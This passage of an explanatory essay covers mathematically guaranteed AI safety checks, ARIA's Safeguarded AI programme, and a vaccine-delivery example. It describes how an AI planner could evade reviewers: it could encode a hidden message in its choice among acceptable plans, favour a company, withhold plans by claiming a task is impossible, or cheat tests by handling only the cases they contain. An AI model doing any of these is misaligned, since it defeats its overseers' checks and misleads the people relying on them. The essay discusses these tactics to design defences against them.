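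Biology is a harder test. One critic argued that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating a whole human body, molecule by molecule. Ammann replies that a cautious check could test only whether any of the virus's proteins would let it enter a human cell. Such a check would also reject some useful gene therapies, and she admits that building a defence on such checks is beyond current capabilities. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the framework, suggests in a comment that DNA synthesis machines should make only sequences on a list approved by a safety board. This would make the machine's check easy, but the board would still have to judge every sequence on the list.

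Another commenter, who had attended the workshop where the framework was drafted, called it "vaporware". He complained that its advocates talk about narrow, well-understood domains when asked whether it is feasible, and about AI in general when asked why it matters. He also thought monitoring would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. This last objection is weak, because the guarantee depends on the model, which the monitor tests. The complaint about scope is stronger, since Ammann herself considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular people do. She recommends it for domains with solid science behind them, such as electricity grids and supply chains.

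### What the programme has built

The charge of vaporware was made less than a year after the framework appeared, so it doesn't account for later work. The UK's Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme that davidad launched and Ammann now directs, with davidad as technical adviser. The programme first aimed to show that AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only with such guarantees.

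Both aims have changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad says he stopped a plan to fund specialised AI models because general ones were improving so fast that they would soon be able to do the work. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on such checks has become less likely. The £18 million meant for the specialised models went into software tools for writing and checking proofs.

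ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page also reports that the agency dropped a planned second round of funding for applications in the physical world and turned to cybersecurity. The project closest to planning is about pharmaceutical supply chains. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and is working with companies on applications. This is useful groundwork, but it isn't yet a planner that can certify its deliveries. Ammann's thesis lists transport routing among the possible applications.

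ARIA says it moved to cybersecurity because the need is urgent. Software is also where this kind of proof has the best record, because a program is already a formal object and needs much less of a world model. Ammann mentions an earlier American programme whose verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Such proofs used to take a lot of expert labour, and ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce them for software and hardware in everyday use. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a thesis from May 2026, describes methods for training models to write verified code, but concludes that they narrow but do not close the gap between specification and verified code.

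Proving that a plan is acceptable is still mostly a research programme. The best argument for it may be one that davidad makes about training. A model can cheat on tests by handling only the cases they contain, but a proof has to cover every case, so a proof checker is much harder to fool.

### When each kind of proof fits

| | Proof of procedure | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| What it shows | An approved computation produced the plan | The plan meets a stated condition in an approved model |
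| What people have to write down first | The exact computation | The condition and the model |
| Who can have made the plan | Only the approved system | Anyone |
| What it misses | Faults in the procedure | Faults in the model, and harms that the condition leaves out |

For some tasks, it is only possible to prove how the output was made. In jessicat's problem of the forbidden strings, no feasible check can show that a string is permitted, but a proof that it came from joint coin tosses is convincing. Bob's share of the merger result also needs such a proof, because Alice can't tell from the bit alone whether it is right.

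The problem with a certificate is that the planner can still choose among all the plans that meet the condition. If the reviewers only require a route of length 8 or less, S–A–T and S–B–T both pass, and the planner can choose the one that goes past a favoured company's petrol station. If 1,024 plans are acceptable, its choice can also encode a secret ten-bit message.

In her reply to her critics, Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the solution is the only one. The four numbers already prove this for the shortest route. Any other route must use the road A–T, which is 2 longer than the difference between the numbers at its ends, so the route's length is at least 7. The planner can then only give the answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit. Most real plans have many acceptable versions, and for these Ammann would accept a limit on how much information the planner's choice among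 them can carry.

Certificates can also expose a planner that withholds plans. If the planner says no route is shorter than 5, the four numbers prove that claim. Reviewers could therefore reject any claim that a task is impossible unless it comes with a proof, at least for tasks where a short proof is available.

### Using both for one plan

Suppose a health service has to deliver 900 vaccine doses to 40 clinics tomorrow, using three vans that hold 320 doses each. It could divide the work as follows.

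1. The health service writes down the fixed limits. Every clinic gets at least ten doses, no van is overloaded, and no dose spends more than six hours outside a refrigerator. The road authority supplies a map with cautious travel times.
2. An approved model forecasts how many doses each clinic will need. Nobody can write down a test for a good forecast in advance, so the host proves that the approved model computed it from the agreed records, with a seed from a joint coin toss.
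3. Any planner at all can propose the loads and timetables. A short program adds up the doses and the hours and rejects the plan if it breaks a limit.
4. Staff review the forecast and decide which patients come first. During the deliveries, a monitor compares the vans' progress with the map and sends a van to the nearest refrigerator if it falls too far behind.

If two vans break down and the planner reports that the delivery is impossible, it can prove this in one line, because the 40 clinics need at least 400 doses and the remaining van holds 320.

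The proof of inference exposes a host that saves money by running a cheaper forecasting model, and the short program catches an overloaded van no matter who planned the load. But if the approved model regularly underestimates demand in poor districts, its forecast passes both checks. The staff have to find that fault themselves by comparing earlier forecasts with the number of patients who came. They also have to notice any limit missing from the list, such as a rule against sending doses to a clinic that is closed tomorrow.
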